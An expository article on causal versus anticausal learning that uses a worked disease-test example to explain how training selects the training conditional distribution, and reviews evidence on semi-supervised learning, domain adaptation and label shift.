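# Anticausal learning and the mismatch between training and deployment conditional distributions

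## Conditional distributions, causes and what a model learns

Anticausal learning is machine learning in which a model predicts a cause from its effect, such as a disease from a test result or the digit someone meant to write from an image of their handwriting. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) contrasts it with causal prediction, which runs from cause to effect, and remarks that the anticausal direction may seem unnatural but occurs throughout machine learning. The distinction matters because a trained model learns the conditional distribution in its training data, and its users may need a different one. For example, the disease may be rarer in a new hospital than in the training data. Or a doctor may want to know what will happen if she gives a drug, when the data only record what happened to people who took it. Which of these mismatches arise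 and whether anyone can correct them depend a good deal on which variable causes which.

All of this takes a little probability theory and a little causal vocabulary. One example is enough to introduce both.

### A disease and a test

Take a disease that 10% of people have, and a test that comes out positive in 90% of the sick and in 10% of the healthy. (The numbers are invented.) Write Y for the state of health and X for the test result. A group of 1,000 people who match these rates exactly looks like this:

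| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Dividing every count by 1,000 turns the four inner cells into the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of values. For example, the probability of being sick and testing positive is 9%. The totals in the margins become the marginal distributions P(Y), with 10% sick, and P(X), with 18% positive.

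A conditional distribution describes how one variable is distributed among the cases in which another variable has a given value. Of the 180 people with a positive test, 90 are sick, so P(sick|positive) is 50%. Of the 820 with a negative test, 10 are sick, so P(sick|negative) is about 1.2%. These figures give P(Y|X), where X is the test result and Y is whether the person is sick. P(X|Y) instead conditions on whether the person is sick. Of the 100 sick people, 90 test positive, so P(positive|sick) is 90%. P(sick|positive) and P(positive|sick) have the same numerator, the 90 people who are sick and test positive, but the denominator is 180 in the first and 100 in the second.

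Bayes' rule converts one conditional into the other. The joint probability equals P(Y)P(X|Y) and also equals P(X)P(Y|X), so

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X),

and with the numbers above, 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5.

People often confuse these two probabilities, including people whose job is to read tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer problem of this kind. It lists the "inverse fallacy" among the common errors, which means taking the test's hit rate among the sick for the probability that a person with a positive test is sick. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes another study, in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians about a colon cancer test with a prevalence of 0.3%,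 a hit rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. The probability of cancer given a positive test is about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians got the same facts as counts of people, 16 of them found the right answer, which suggests that drawing the table helps.

The inverse fallacy is the simplest case of a mismatch between conditionals. The 90% is a perfectly correct number. It answers another question.

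### What the training loss selects

A model that predicts Y from X outputs a distribution q(y|x) over the possible answers for each input x. Training penalizes bad outputs, usually with log loss, −log q(y|x), where y is the true answer. This loss is small when the model gives the true answer a high probability, and infinite when the model gives it zero probability. Log loss is also called cross-entropy and, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), is often used to train neural networks.

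Training lowers the average loss over the training data. With plenty of data, that average is close to the expected loss under the distribution P from which the data came:

L(q) = − Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) log q(y|x).

Suppose the model is flexible enough to choose its output separately for every x. Then one can look at a single x and forget the rest. Shorten P(y|x) to p(y) and q(y|x) to q(y), and compare the expected loss of q with the expected loss of p itself:

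excess loss = − Σ p(y) log q(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y) = − Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)],

where the sums run over the answers with p(y) above zero. The natural logarithm obeys log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Hence

excess loss ≥ − Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = 1 − Σ q(y) ≥ 0.

When outcomes follow a distribution p, no distribution q has a lower expected log loss than p, and q has the same loss only if it is identical to p. The amount by which q's expected loss exceeds p's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is therefore the training conditional, the conditional distribution P(Y|X) of the training data.

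In the disease example, a model that gives people with a positive test a 50% chance of being sick has an expected loss of 0.693 on those people. A model that commits the inverse fallacy and outputs 90% has an expected loss of 1.204, as does a model that ignores the test and outputs the prevalence of 10%.

The logarithmic loss belongs to a family of penalties called strictly proper scoring rules, which also includes the squared error of a probability (the Brier score). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review this family in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. One theorem in their review states that a rule is strictly proper if and only if its expected value is lowest at the true conditional and nowhere else, so replacing one such rule with another does not change the target. The theorem covers only inputs that occur with some probability in the data. For an input that never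 occurs in training, the loss does not constrain the output.

The loss L(q) evaluates q using only P(x) and P(y|x), both of which come from the training data. No term represents the hospital where the model will be installed or what the doctor will do with its output. The required conditional, meaning the one a given use calls for, may or may not be the same as the one that training selects, and a low training loss is not evidence of whether they match.

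Real models only approximate this target. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that training minimises the loss only approximately, and over a restricted family of predictors that probably does not contain the true probabilities. They prove a weaker result, that a model is close to calibrated if no gentle readjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out positive. This is much weaker than learning the full conditional, since a model that outputs 10% for everybody in the table is perfectly calibrated but of no use to any patient. "The model learns the training conditional" is therefore an idealisation that assumes a learner with unlimited data and skill, but the mismatches between training and use remain even under that assumption.

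Language models fit the same scheme. The input is the text so far and the output is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Pretraining and later fine-tuning on example answers both minimize cross-entropy, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution plus a constant (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026). The minimum is therefore reached when the model matches the distribution of the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the fitting of a probability distribution to data, and traces some of the models' errors to that fit. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the calibrated probability is that a token comes next, not that an assertion is true. A popular falsehood is a likely continuation, so a model with perfect token probabilities will give it a high probability. Training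 on rewards, which usually follows, instead concentrates probability on the preferred responses and, according to the same paper, makes the model overconfident.

### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

The counts in the table don't indicate that the disease causes the test result; that knowledge comes from medicine. Researchers record such knowledge in a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Here the graph is Y → X.

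A structural causal model adds the workings. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as a set of assignments, one per variable: a function computes each variable from its direct causes and from a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. They usually assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. For the test, let U and V be two independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

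Y := sick if U < 0.1, otherwise healthy

X := positive if Y is sick and V < 0.9, or if Y is healthy and V < 0.1; otherwise negative

The sign := assigns the value of the right side to the left side, as in a programming language, so the two sides cannot be swapped. Running these two lines 1,000 times produces the table above, apart from random variation. The line for X is the mechanism, the process that produces the effect from its cause, and is written P(X|Y) in probability notation.

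An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces the line for X with the constant x and leaves every other line alone. Suppose a clerk stamps "positive" on every patient's card. The line for Y has not changed, so 10% of the patients are still sick, and P(sick|do(X=positive)) is 10%. Among patients whose cards are positive because of the test result, 50% are sick, so observing a positive result and setting it give different probabilities. Setting Y gives the same probability as observing it: if an experimenter infected people at random, 90% of them would test positive, which equals P(positive|sick). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use this asymmetry to define causation. In their definition, one variable has a causal effect on another if setting it to different values leads to different distributions of the other.

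Data on two variables cannot show which one causes the other without further assumptions. A second program could draw the test result first, positive with a probability of 18%, and then draw the state of health, sick with a probability of 50% after a positive result and about 1.2% after a negative one. It would produce the same joint distribution as the first program, but in its world the clerk with the stamp would make half the patients ill. A million more patient records would give more precise estimates of the four cells but would not help distinguish the two programs.

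Two variables can also correlate because a third variable, called a confounder, influences both. European countries with more storks have more births, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) lists three possible explanations: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, influences both. All three causal graphs can produce exactly the same observations. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a toy example from genetics in which two genes correlate equally strongly with a trait, so both predict it equally well as long as they are only measured. One gene causes the trait, so knocking it out changes the trait. The other only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out does not change the trait.

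The disease becomes a confounder as soon as a third variable enters the example. Say that 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy run a fever, whatever their test result. Then

P(fever|positive) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%,

P(fever|do(X=positive)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

Both lines average the fever rates of the sick and the healthy, but with different weights. The observational line uses P(Y|positive), because a positive test is evidence about the disease. The interventional line uses P(Y), because a rubber-stamped result carries no information about the disease. Computing the second line from data is called adjusting for the confounder, and it requires a record of the confounder.

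The definition of "confounder" is not fully settled. Epidemiologists traditionally used the word for any pre-exposure variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none. They propose using the word only for members of a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of variables where adjusting for all of them removes all confounding but adjusting for only some of them does not. The disease in the fever example is a confounder under both definitions.

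### Two ways to split one distribution

The derivation of Bayes' rule used two factorisations of the joint distribution, P(Y)P(X|Y) and P(X)P(Y|X), which are equally valid algebraically. The probability that a person is sick and tests positive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by the first and 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 by the second.

Only P(Y)P(X|Y) follows the causal direction, though. One factor describes how common the disease is, and the other describes how the test reacts to it. The manufacturer can measure the 90% and the 10% in a laboratory and print them on the box, but can't do the same for the 50%, because it depends on who takes the test. Each factor of P(X)P(Y|X) depends on both the prevalence and the test's chemistry. With more variables, there are many ways to factorise the joint distribution. The causal factorisation is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, and Schölkopf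 notes that no other factorisation splits the distribution into its mechanisms.

A non-medical example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen shows why the split is useful. The distribution of weather station altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of temperature given altitude should be much the same in both countries, because the physics relating the two is the same. The distribution of altitude given temperature may differ, so a model that learned it in Austria may predict poorly in Switzerland.

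A doctor with a test result needs P(Y|X), the blended factor, so her task is anticausal. If the patient comes from the same population as the training data, the probability of disease is 50%, and a model trained with log loss will give that answer. If she asks what share of sick patients the test catches, the answer is 90%. If she has just learned about the clerk and his stamp, the probability of disease is 10%. All three are correct probabilities about the same clinic and test, but training a model to predict Y from X gives only the 50%, so it matters whether the model's use requires the training conditional.

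## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

A prediction task is causal if the input X is a cause of the output Y, and anticausal if X is an effect of Y. Telling which requires knowing how the data came about, which is often not clear from the task's name.

### One task, either direction

Schölkopf and colleagues count the recognition of handwritten digits as anticausal because the writer's intention moves the hand, and the movement leaves the image.

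That description fits if the labels record what the writers meant, for instance because each writer copied digits from a printed form. But if an annotator assigns the labels by looking at the finished images, the labels are effects of the images. If someone adds a top stroke to a finished 1, the annotator's label changes to 7, but the writer still meant a 1. Predicting the annotator's label is therefore a causal task and predicting the writer's intention is an anticausal one, even though the two labels agree on almost every image and the trained programs could be identical.

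With text, the ambiguity is everywhere. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sorted the common tasks of language processing by direction. Their rule of thumb is that whichever text existed first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other one from it. An article exists before its summary and a sentence before a linguist's analysis of it, so summarising and parsing are causal tasks. Guessing a trait of the author from a text is anticausal. Other tasks can go either way:

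| Task | Causal if | Anticausal if |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a digit | an annotator reads the finished image | the writer has the digit before writing |
| Classifying the intent of a message | another person labels the text | the author states the intent, then writes |
| Answering a question | the question came first | the answer came first |
| Translating English into Spanish | the English text is the original | the Spanish text is the original |

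Two well-known question-answering datasets differ in causal direction. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about informative passages chosen beforehand, so the answer came first and predicting it from the question is an anticausal task. Natural Questions starts from search queries, for which annotators then found answers, so the same task is causal. Translation is harder to classify because the usual collections mix sentence pairs translated in either direction, and nothing in a pair indicates which sentence is the original. Jin and colleagues recommend that people who collect text data record the causal direction.

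They count the sentiment of reviews as anticausal, because an opinion leads someone to write the review. The direction again depends on the label. A third person's judgment of the review's tone is an effect of the text, but if the label is the reviewer's own star rating, the opinion causes both the stars and the text, and neither causes the other. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2021 study as a chapter, lists sentiment among the cases where the direction is not evident in advance.

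Many real prediction tasks use both causes and effects of the target as inputs, so they are neither purely causal nor purely anticausal. A doctor diagnosing a disease usually knows the patient's age and smoking habits, which may contribute to the disease, as well as a fever and a test result, which the disease may have caused.

### Why the direction should matter

The argument depends on the independence of cause and mechanism, the assumption that P(cause) and P(effect|cause) carry no information about each other and can change separately. The two variables themselves can still be statistically dependent, as the disease and the test result strongly are. But how common the disease is tells us nothing about the chemistry of the test, and a new batch of tests does not change how common the disease is.

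Schölkopf and colleagues find the assumption plausible for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever their input. One of their examples is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. The basic process may well be the same in different species although the sequences differ. The assumption is less safe for human activities. Jin and colleagues apply it to question answering, where one person asks and another answers, and either could be replaced without affecting the other. They add that it may fail in a classroom, where a teacher who knows the students adapts her questions to them.

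"No information" has a precise version in terms of program length. Let K stand for the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given distribution, and write C for the cause and E for the effect. Then, up to a constant,

K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C|E)).

The left part means that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the cause and the mechanism. Describing the effect first and then the cause given the effect may take longer, because the two parts repeat some information.

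The disease example shows why the backward direction is different. Suppose the prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% and the test stays the same. The share of positive results rises from 18% to 26%, and the probability that a person with a positive result is sick rises from 50% to 69%. The change in P(Y) alone has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X).

Continuous quantities behave similarly. Schölkopf and colleagues use a cause Y and an effect X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are both uniform. Suppose, for example, that Y ranges from 0 to 1 and the noise from 0 to 0.5. The average effect of a given cause is then Y + 0.25, a straight line. The average cause behind a given effect follows a line that bends at X = 0.5 and X = 1, with slope 1/2 before the first bend, 1 between the two and 1/2 after the second. The density of X has corners at the same two points, since it rises until 0.5, stays flat until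 1 and then falls. A large sample of X values is therefore enough to show where the rule for predicting Y has to bend, even without any Y values. Y values alone don't help find the line for predicting X, because Y would have the same uniform distribution whatever that line was.

The first of two predictions that follow concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many inputs without outputs. Unlabelled inputs improve only the estimate of P(X). In a causal task, P(X) is the distribution of the cause, so a better estimate of it doesn't help to learn the mechanism P(Y|X), and Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" there. A pharmacologist who predicts recovery from the dose of a drug could use a list of 10,000 further doses to learn how many patients take each dose, but not how many of them recover.

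Extra unlabelled inputs may help in an anticausal task. Suppose a clinic knows from the packaging that a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The clinic has 20 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, 4 of them sick, so it estimates a prevalence of 20% and a 69% chance of disease after a positive test. It then obtains 10,000 results from patients with no recorded diagnosis, and 18% are positive. At prevalence p, the share of positives is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so the unlabelled results correct the estimated prevalence to about 10% and the chance of disease after a positive test to about 50%.

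Semi-supervised learning methods usually assume some link between inputs and outputs. One common assumption is that cases in the same cluster share an output, and another is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few cases. Both assumptions make sense when each class generates its own cluster of inputs, which is the anticausal situation.

The other prediction is that P(Y|X) should be more stable in causal tasks than in anticausal ones. In a causal task, P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so it should stay the same when the input distribution changes. In an anticausal task, P(Y|X) changes when the class frequencies change, as they do under label shift. The link between P(X) and P(Y|X) in anticausal tasks makes unlabelled inputs useful, but it also means that the P(Y|X) learned in training may not hold in deployment.

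Both predictions have exceptions. If the relation is linear and all the distributions are Gaussian (bell curves), there is no asymmetry between the two directions. Schölkopf and colleagues also point out that, even in a causal task, a model may need adapting to new inputs although P(Y|X) is the same. Learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense, so the model may not approximate P(Y|X) well where the new inputs lie.

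The annotated digits are a more awkward exception. Unlabelled images almost certainly help predict the annotator's label, even though the task is causal by definition and they should therefore be useless. Images of 7s form a cluster because their writers meant 7, and the annotator's labels follow the clusters because annotators learned to read from the same kind of handwriting. The mechanism (reading) carries information about the cause (the images), since people have adapted one to the other. Jin and colleagues mention "co-evolved" mechanisms as one way the independence assumption can fail. Independence makes unlabelled inputs useless, and the causal direction is only a guide to where independence is likely to hold. That guide seems good for physical processes but is doubtful for anything people write for others to read.

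### How quickly the loss falls

The argument so far only concerns whether unlabelled data help. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, worked out how much. In their model a learner has m labelled examples from a source population and n unlabelled inputs from the target population, where the predictor will work. They ask how fast the excess loss shrinks as m and n grow, meaning the expected log loss above that of the best possible predictor. The distribution of the cause has one unknown parameter, and so does the distribution of the effect for each value of the cause. With k possible inputs in the causal task and k′ classes in the anticausal one, the rates are, up to constant factors:

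| Task | Mechanism in the target | Distribution of the cause in the target | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | same | same or different | k/m |
| Causal | different | same or different | does not go to zero |
| Anticausal | same | same | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | same | different | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | different | same | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | different | different | (k′ + 1)/n |

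The causal rows do not contain n, which means that unlabelled inputs do not help. If the mechanism has changed in the causal case, no amount of data of either kind will repair the predictor. In the anticausal rows, each parameter adds a loss of about one divided by the number of examples that carry information about it. For example, if only the class frequencies have changed, all m + n examples help to estimate the k′ parameters of the mechanism, but only the n unlabelled inputs help to estimate the one parameter for the frequencies.

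Some of these results are too good to hold outside the model. When nothing has changed, an unlabelled input reduces the loss at the same rate as a labelled example. When everything has changed, unlabelled inputs alone are enough to learn the classifier. Both results assume that the learner knows the families of distributions in advance and that the mixture of inputs determines the parameters uniquely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding. Mixtures of Gaussians, for example, satisfy it only up to swapping the labels. Similarly, someone with a thousand unlabelled texts in an unknown script might sort the characters into clusters but could not tell which cluster means 7.

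The assumption fails for mixtures of yes/no variables, such as the disease test. Unlabelled results give only the share of positives, 18%, which is not enough to determine three unknowns: the prevalence, the hit rate and the false positive rate. For example, a prevalence of 20%, a hit rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% also give 18% positives, but the chance of disease after a positive test is then 56% instead of 50%. The clinic with 20 diagnosed patients could use its unlabelled results only because two of the three numbers came from the box.

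The result in the causal rows follows almost directly from an assumption about the learner's prior, the probabilities it gives to the parameters before it sees any data. Wu and colleagues assume that the parameters of the cause and of the mechanism are independent in the prior, which is the Bayesian form of the independence of cause and mechanism. A learner with a prior without this independence will draw conclusions about the mechanism from unlabelled causes, rightly or wrongly. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) tracks how much probability the learner assigns to the true mechanism over 10,000 random simulated experiments. When the prior correlated cause and mechanism, extra observations of the cause slowed learning, and adding more of them slowed it further. Unlabelled inputs can therefore do harm in causal tasks if a method assumes a link between cause and mechanism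 that doesn't exist.

### Inputs that mix causes and effects

The patient record with risk factors and symptoms falls outside both of the pure cases. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the argument to it. They divide the useful inputs into causes of Y, effects of Y, and other causes of those effects, such as a recent vaccination that can turn a test positive in a healthy person. If the inputs include at least one effect, unlabelled records can help. The reason is an identity:

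P(effects|causes) = Σᵧ P(effects|y, causes) P(y|causes).

The left side can be estimated without labels. Bayes' rule combines the two factors on the right into the probability of disease given the whole record. Suppose unlabelled records of heavy smokers fall into two groups, one with normal lung function and one with poor. The sizes of the groups are evidence about how many of these smokers have the disease, and their positions on the lung-function scale are evidence about what the disease does to the lungs.

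The records must contain the effects together with the other inputs. Vaccinations paired with test results would improve the diagnosis, but a list of vaccinations or smoking habits alone would not. Moore and colleagues use this in a method that fits a separate generator to each mechanism (or fits two of them jointly), produces synthetic labelled records and trains an ordinary classifier on them. They report better results than existing methods on simulated and real data. But the method takes the causal graph as given, so users must already have sorted the inputs correctly.

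Causal direction also matters when nobody has all the data in one place. Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues studied how to combine predictors that use different variables, such as one from a hospital and one from a laboratory, in *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors* (2024). Their setting has a yes/no output Y and two continuous inputs, X₁ and X₂, and the analyst has only averages, variances and covariances. They choose the maximum-entropy distribution among the many joint distributions that match these statistics, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond them. They do this in causal order, starting with the cause and then modelling the effect given the cause.

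If the inputs are causes of Y, this procedure produces logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the inputs are effects of Y, it produces linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and applies Bayes' rule. With the complete set of figures, the causal assumption makes little difference to the result, because the lines that separate the predicted classes have the same slope in both cases, although they need not coincide.

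That changes when a figure is missing. Suppose the hospital has recorded X₁ together with the diagnosis, the laboratory has recorded X₁ together with X₂, and nobody has recorded X₂ together with the diagnosis. If X₁ and X₂ are risk factors, such as weight and alcohol consumption, the merged predictor gives X₂ a weight of zero, because a correlation between two causes is no evidence of either one's effect on Y. If they are symptoms, such as temperature and heart rate, the predictor does use X₂. The disease would naturally explain why the symptoms occur together, so a symptom that accompanies a known sign of the disease is probably a sign of it too. The same records therefore support different predictors depending on whether X₁ and X₂ are causes or effects of the disease. The inference about the second symptom is a guess, and would mislead if the two symptoms occurred together for another reason,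 such as age.

### The 2012 re-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues checked their prediction about unlabelled data against published results from three other studies rather than running new experiments. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and looked at where semi-supervised learning had helped.

The smallest of the three comparisons used eight benchmark datasets with 100 labelled examples each, on which other researchers had tested eleven semi-supervised methods. Only one dataset counted as causal. The methods did not significantly improve accuracy on it, but they did on most of the others. One problem with this comparison is the tiny number of datasets. Another is that the methods had access to the test inputs during training, which could raise their scores whatever the causal direction. They also were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers used as the baseline.

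A comparison on 26 datasets from the public UCI repository avoided both problems. It used self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on its own labels, so without unlabelled inputs it is the same as the baseline. Self-training with six different classifiers significantly reduced errors on several of the anticausal datasets, but not on the three causal ones.

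Schölkopf and colleagues could run a statistical test on the regression data, where the output is a number instead of a class. Before the analysis, they judged seven of the 31 datasets to be anticausal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the prediction error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156). On the nine causal datasets, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523).

These two p-values are weaker evidence than they look. All seven anticausal datasets improved, which gives the smallest p-value the two-sided test can produce with seven datasets, 2/2⁷ = 0.0156, but seven is a small sample. The causal group's 0.6523 does not show that unlabelled data were useless there, since a test on nine datasets could easily miss a modest benefit. The hypothesis is about the difference between the groups, and a significant result in one alongside a non-significant result in the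 other does not test that difference.

The sorting is a weakness too. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis decided which datasets were causal, and they call their classification subjective. According to Jin and colleagues, for example, the dataset of Boston house prices, which the model predicts from features of the neighbourhood, is causal. A good neighbourhood raises prices, but prices also influence who moves in, and so what the neighbourhood is like a few years later. Schölkopf and colleagues allowed for such cases by counting a dataset as causal if they believed that the dependence was *mainly* due to X causing Y. In the classification data, they also pooled the anticausal datasets with those where a confounder influences both input and output. This is consistent with their argument, which only rules out a benefit in purely causal tasks, but it means that they did not compare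 causal datasets with anticausal ones alone. They called the analysis preliminary, and it still seems so.

### The 2021 study of text

Jin and colleagues studied the same question in language, with more data and an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They began with the assumption behind the argument, that cause and mechanism are independent. If this holds, describing the original text first and then the translation given the original should take fewer bits than the reverse order.

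Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so they approximated it with neural networks. A network trains on a small first portion of the data, and its log loss on the next portion gives the number of bits needed to encode that portion. Then it trains on both, encodes the next, larger portion, and so on. The total is small if the network learns the material quickly. For the data they used speeches in the European Parliament and articles from the website Global Voices, where it is possible to tell originals from translations. The description lengths, in thousands of bits, were:

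| Original → translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 |

In five of the six datasets, the order that starts with the original was shorter. If the order made no difference, five or more out of six would still come up about 11% of the time, and Jin and colleagues know of no established way to calculate significance here. The results also differ by language pair. For Spanish with English and for Spanish with French, the shorter order switches when the original switches, as the assumption requires. For English and French, starting with English is shorter in both datasets, whichever text is the original, which looks like an effect of the languages or the networks rather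 than of causation. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small size of the dataset might explain this, or confounding through the grammar and meanings that the languages share.

The controlled experiment used a toy cipher, ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the text, so the cipher itself has no inherent direction. Adding noise to only one side created a direction. In one dataset, clean English was the cause and a ciphertext with masked, shuffled and inserted words was the effect. In the other, clean ciphertext was the cause and noisy English was the effect. In both datasets, the cause and the mechanism are independent by construction.

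Unlabelled text raised the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text) by 1.84 and 4.05 points in the two causal tasks and by 38.02 and 38.01 points in the two anticausal ones. The gap is in the predicted direction, but the experiment's design probably explains part of its size. The semi-supervised method added training in restoring corrupted text. The anticausal tasks involved recovering clean text from noisy text, so this training covered half of what they required. The causal tasks involved producing noisy text, and no method can predict random noise, which limits how much their scores can rise.

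The largest body of evidence is their survey of published results, which covers 55 cases of semi-supervised learning on causal tasks and 50 on anticausal ones. The mean gain from unlabelled data was 0.04 points in causal tasks and 1.70 in anticausal ones. Unlike the 2012 analysis, this one tested the difference between the groups directly (p = 0.011).

Results varied widely around the averages for the causal tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points, twice that of the anticausal tasks. Unlabelled data therefore often made a considerable difference in causal tasks, sometimes improving results and sometimes worsening them, which one would not expect of data that carry no information. In the simulations with a correlated prior, a learner whose prior wrongly linked the inputs to the mechanism did worse with more inputs. This may explain the losses, but the gains are harder to reconcile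 with the theory.

Publication bias could also produce the gap, but only if it were stronger for anticausal tasks, since a general preference for publishing improvements would raise both averages. Jin and colleagues concede that this is possible, because some tasks have attracted much more work than others. A more specific worry is that causal direction is correlated with the type of output. The survey's clear examples of anticausal tasks, such as sentiment and author traits, involve choosing among a few classes, whereas summaries and parse trees are long and structured. Methods that look for clusters suit tasks with few classes. If these methods work better whenever there are few classes, the survey would show the same gap even if causal direction had no effect. The ROT13 experiment does not have this problem, since both of its directions produce text.

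Both surveys are now dated, and it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the 2021 averages that unlabelled text is useless for causal language tasks. Language models train mostly on unlabelled text, yet they summarise and parse very well, and these are causal tasks. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because their training text contains summaries, translations and answers as well as articles and questions, so it supplies outputs as well as inputs. Annotators and authors also share a language, which makes it doubtful that the inputs and the labelling mechanism were independent to begin with.

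### What a gain from adaptation measures

Jin and colleagues also tested the prediction about stability. They collected studies of domain adaptation, in which a model trains on plenty of labelled data from one domain, such as news, and then adapts to another with a small labelled set. Adaptation improved performance over the unadapted model by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They interpret this as consistent with the theory, under which adaptation should work better in causal tasks, where the mechanism stays the same when the inputs change.

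Larger adaptation gains in causal tasks do not obviously show that P(Y|X) is more stable in those tasks. If P(Y|X) were perfectly stable and the model had learned it well, the unadapted model would already do as well as possible in the new domain, and adaptation would gain nothing. For example, one model might score 80 in both domains, while another drops from 80 to 60 in the new domain and recovers to 70 after adaptation. The second model gains ten points because its training conditional did not carry over. On this reading, the larger gains in causal tasks would suggest less stability.

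The interpretation of Jin and colleagues can be defended with the point about limited data. A model that has learned the mechanism only where its training inputs were dense may perform poorly on new inputs, and a few labelled examples there could be enough for it to learn the rest. A large gain is therefore compatible with either a stable or an unstable mechanism, and its size alone does not distinguish them. The selection of studies is a further complication, because Jin and colleagues left out work on translation that deals with unknown words. They did so because the mechanism may differ there, but this excluded some of the causal tasks in which P(Y|X) was most likely to have changed.

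A more direct test would be to train a model in the old domain, apply it without adaptation in the new one, and compare it with a model trained on plenty of labelled data from the new domain. The gap between them would reflect both a change in P(Y|X) and the first model's imperfect learning. More training data from the old domain, covering the inputs that are common in the new one, would shrink only the part due to imperfect learning.

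## How the required conditional comes to differ from the learned one

A conditional learned in training can be wrong for its use in two ways. First, the same conditional may be needed but have changed since training. The new hospital still needs P(Y|X), the chance of disease given the test result, but P(Y|X) there differs from P(Y|X) in the training data. Second, the user may need a different conditional, even if the world has not changed. The doctor, for example, wants to know what will happen if she gives a drug. Other users may run a model backwards, from its outputs to its inputs, or need predictions that take the model's own output into account.

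If the relationship between inputs and labels has changed since training, new labelled data from the place of use will correct the model, because those data follow the required conditional distribution. Such data will not help if the task requires a different quantity from the one the model learned to estimate. For example, another 100,000 records of who took the drug and who recovered would improve the estimate of P(recovery|drug taken), but the doctor asked for a different quantity.

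A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and the one in deployment. Only some shifts change P(Y|X) and so make the conditional required in deployment differ from the learned one. Causal graphs help identify which shifts do.

### The same test in another hospital

Suppose a hospital trains its model where 10% of patients have the disease, and another hospital installs it where only 1% do. The test is the same, so it still comes out positive in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A group of 1,000 patients at the new hospital looks like this:

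| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 patients with a positive test, 9 are sick, so P(sick|positive) is 8.3%. The model was trained correctly and the test works as before, but the model still outputs 50%. Its expected log loss on these patients is 0.693, compared with 0.287 for a model that outputs 8.3%.

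This calculation assumes that the two hospitals differ only in how many people are sick, but the sick people themselves may well differ too. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, note that a model developed on hospital admissions may be miscalibrated in primary care, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. If the test caught only 60% of these early cases, the chance of disease after a positive result would be 5.7% instead of 8.3%.

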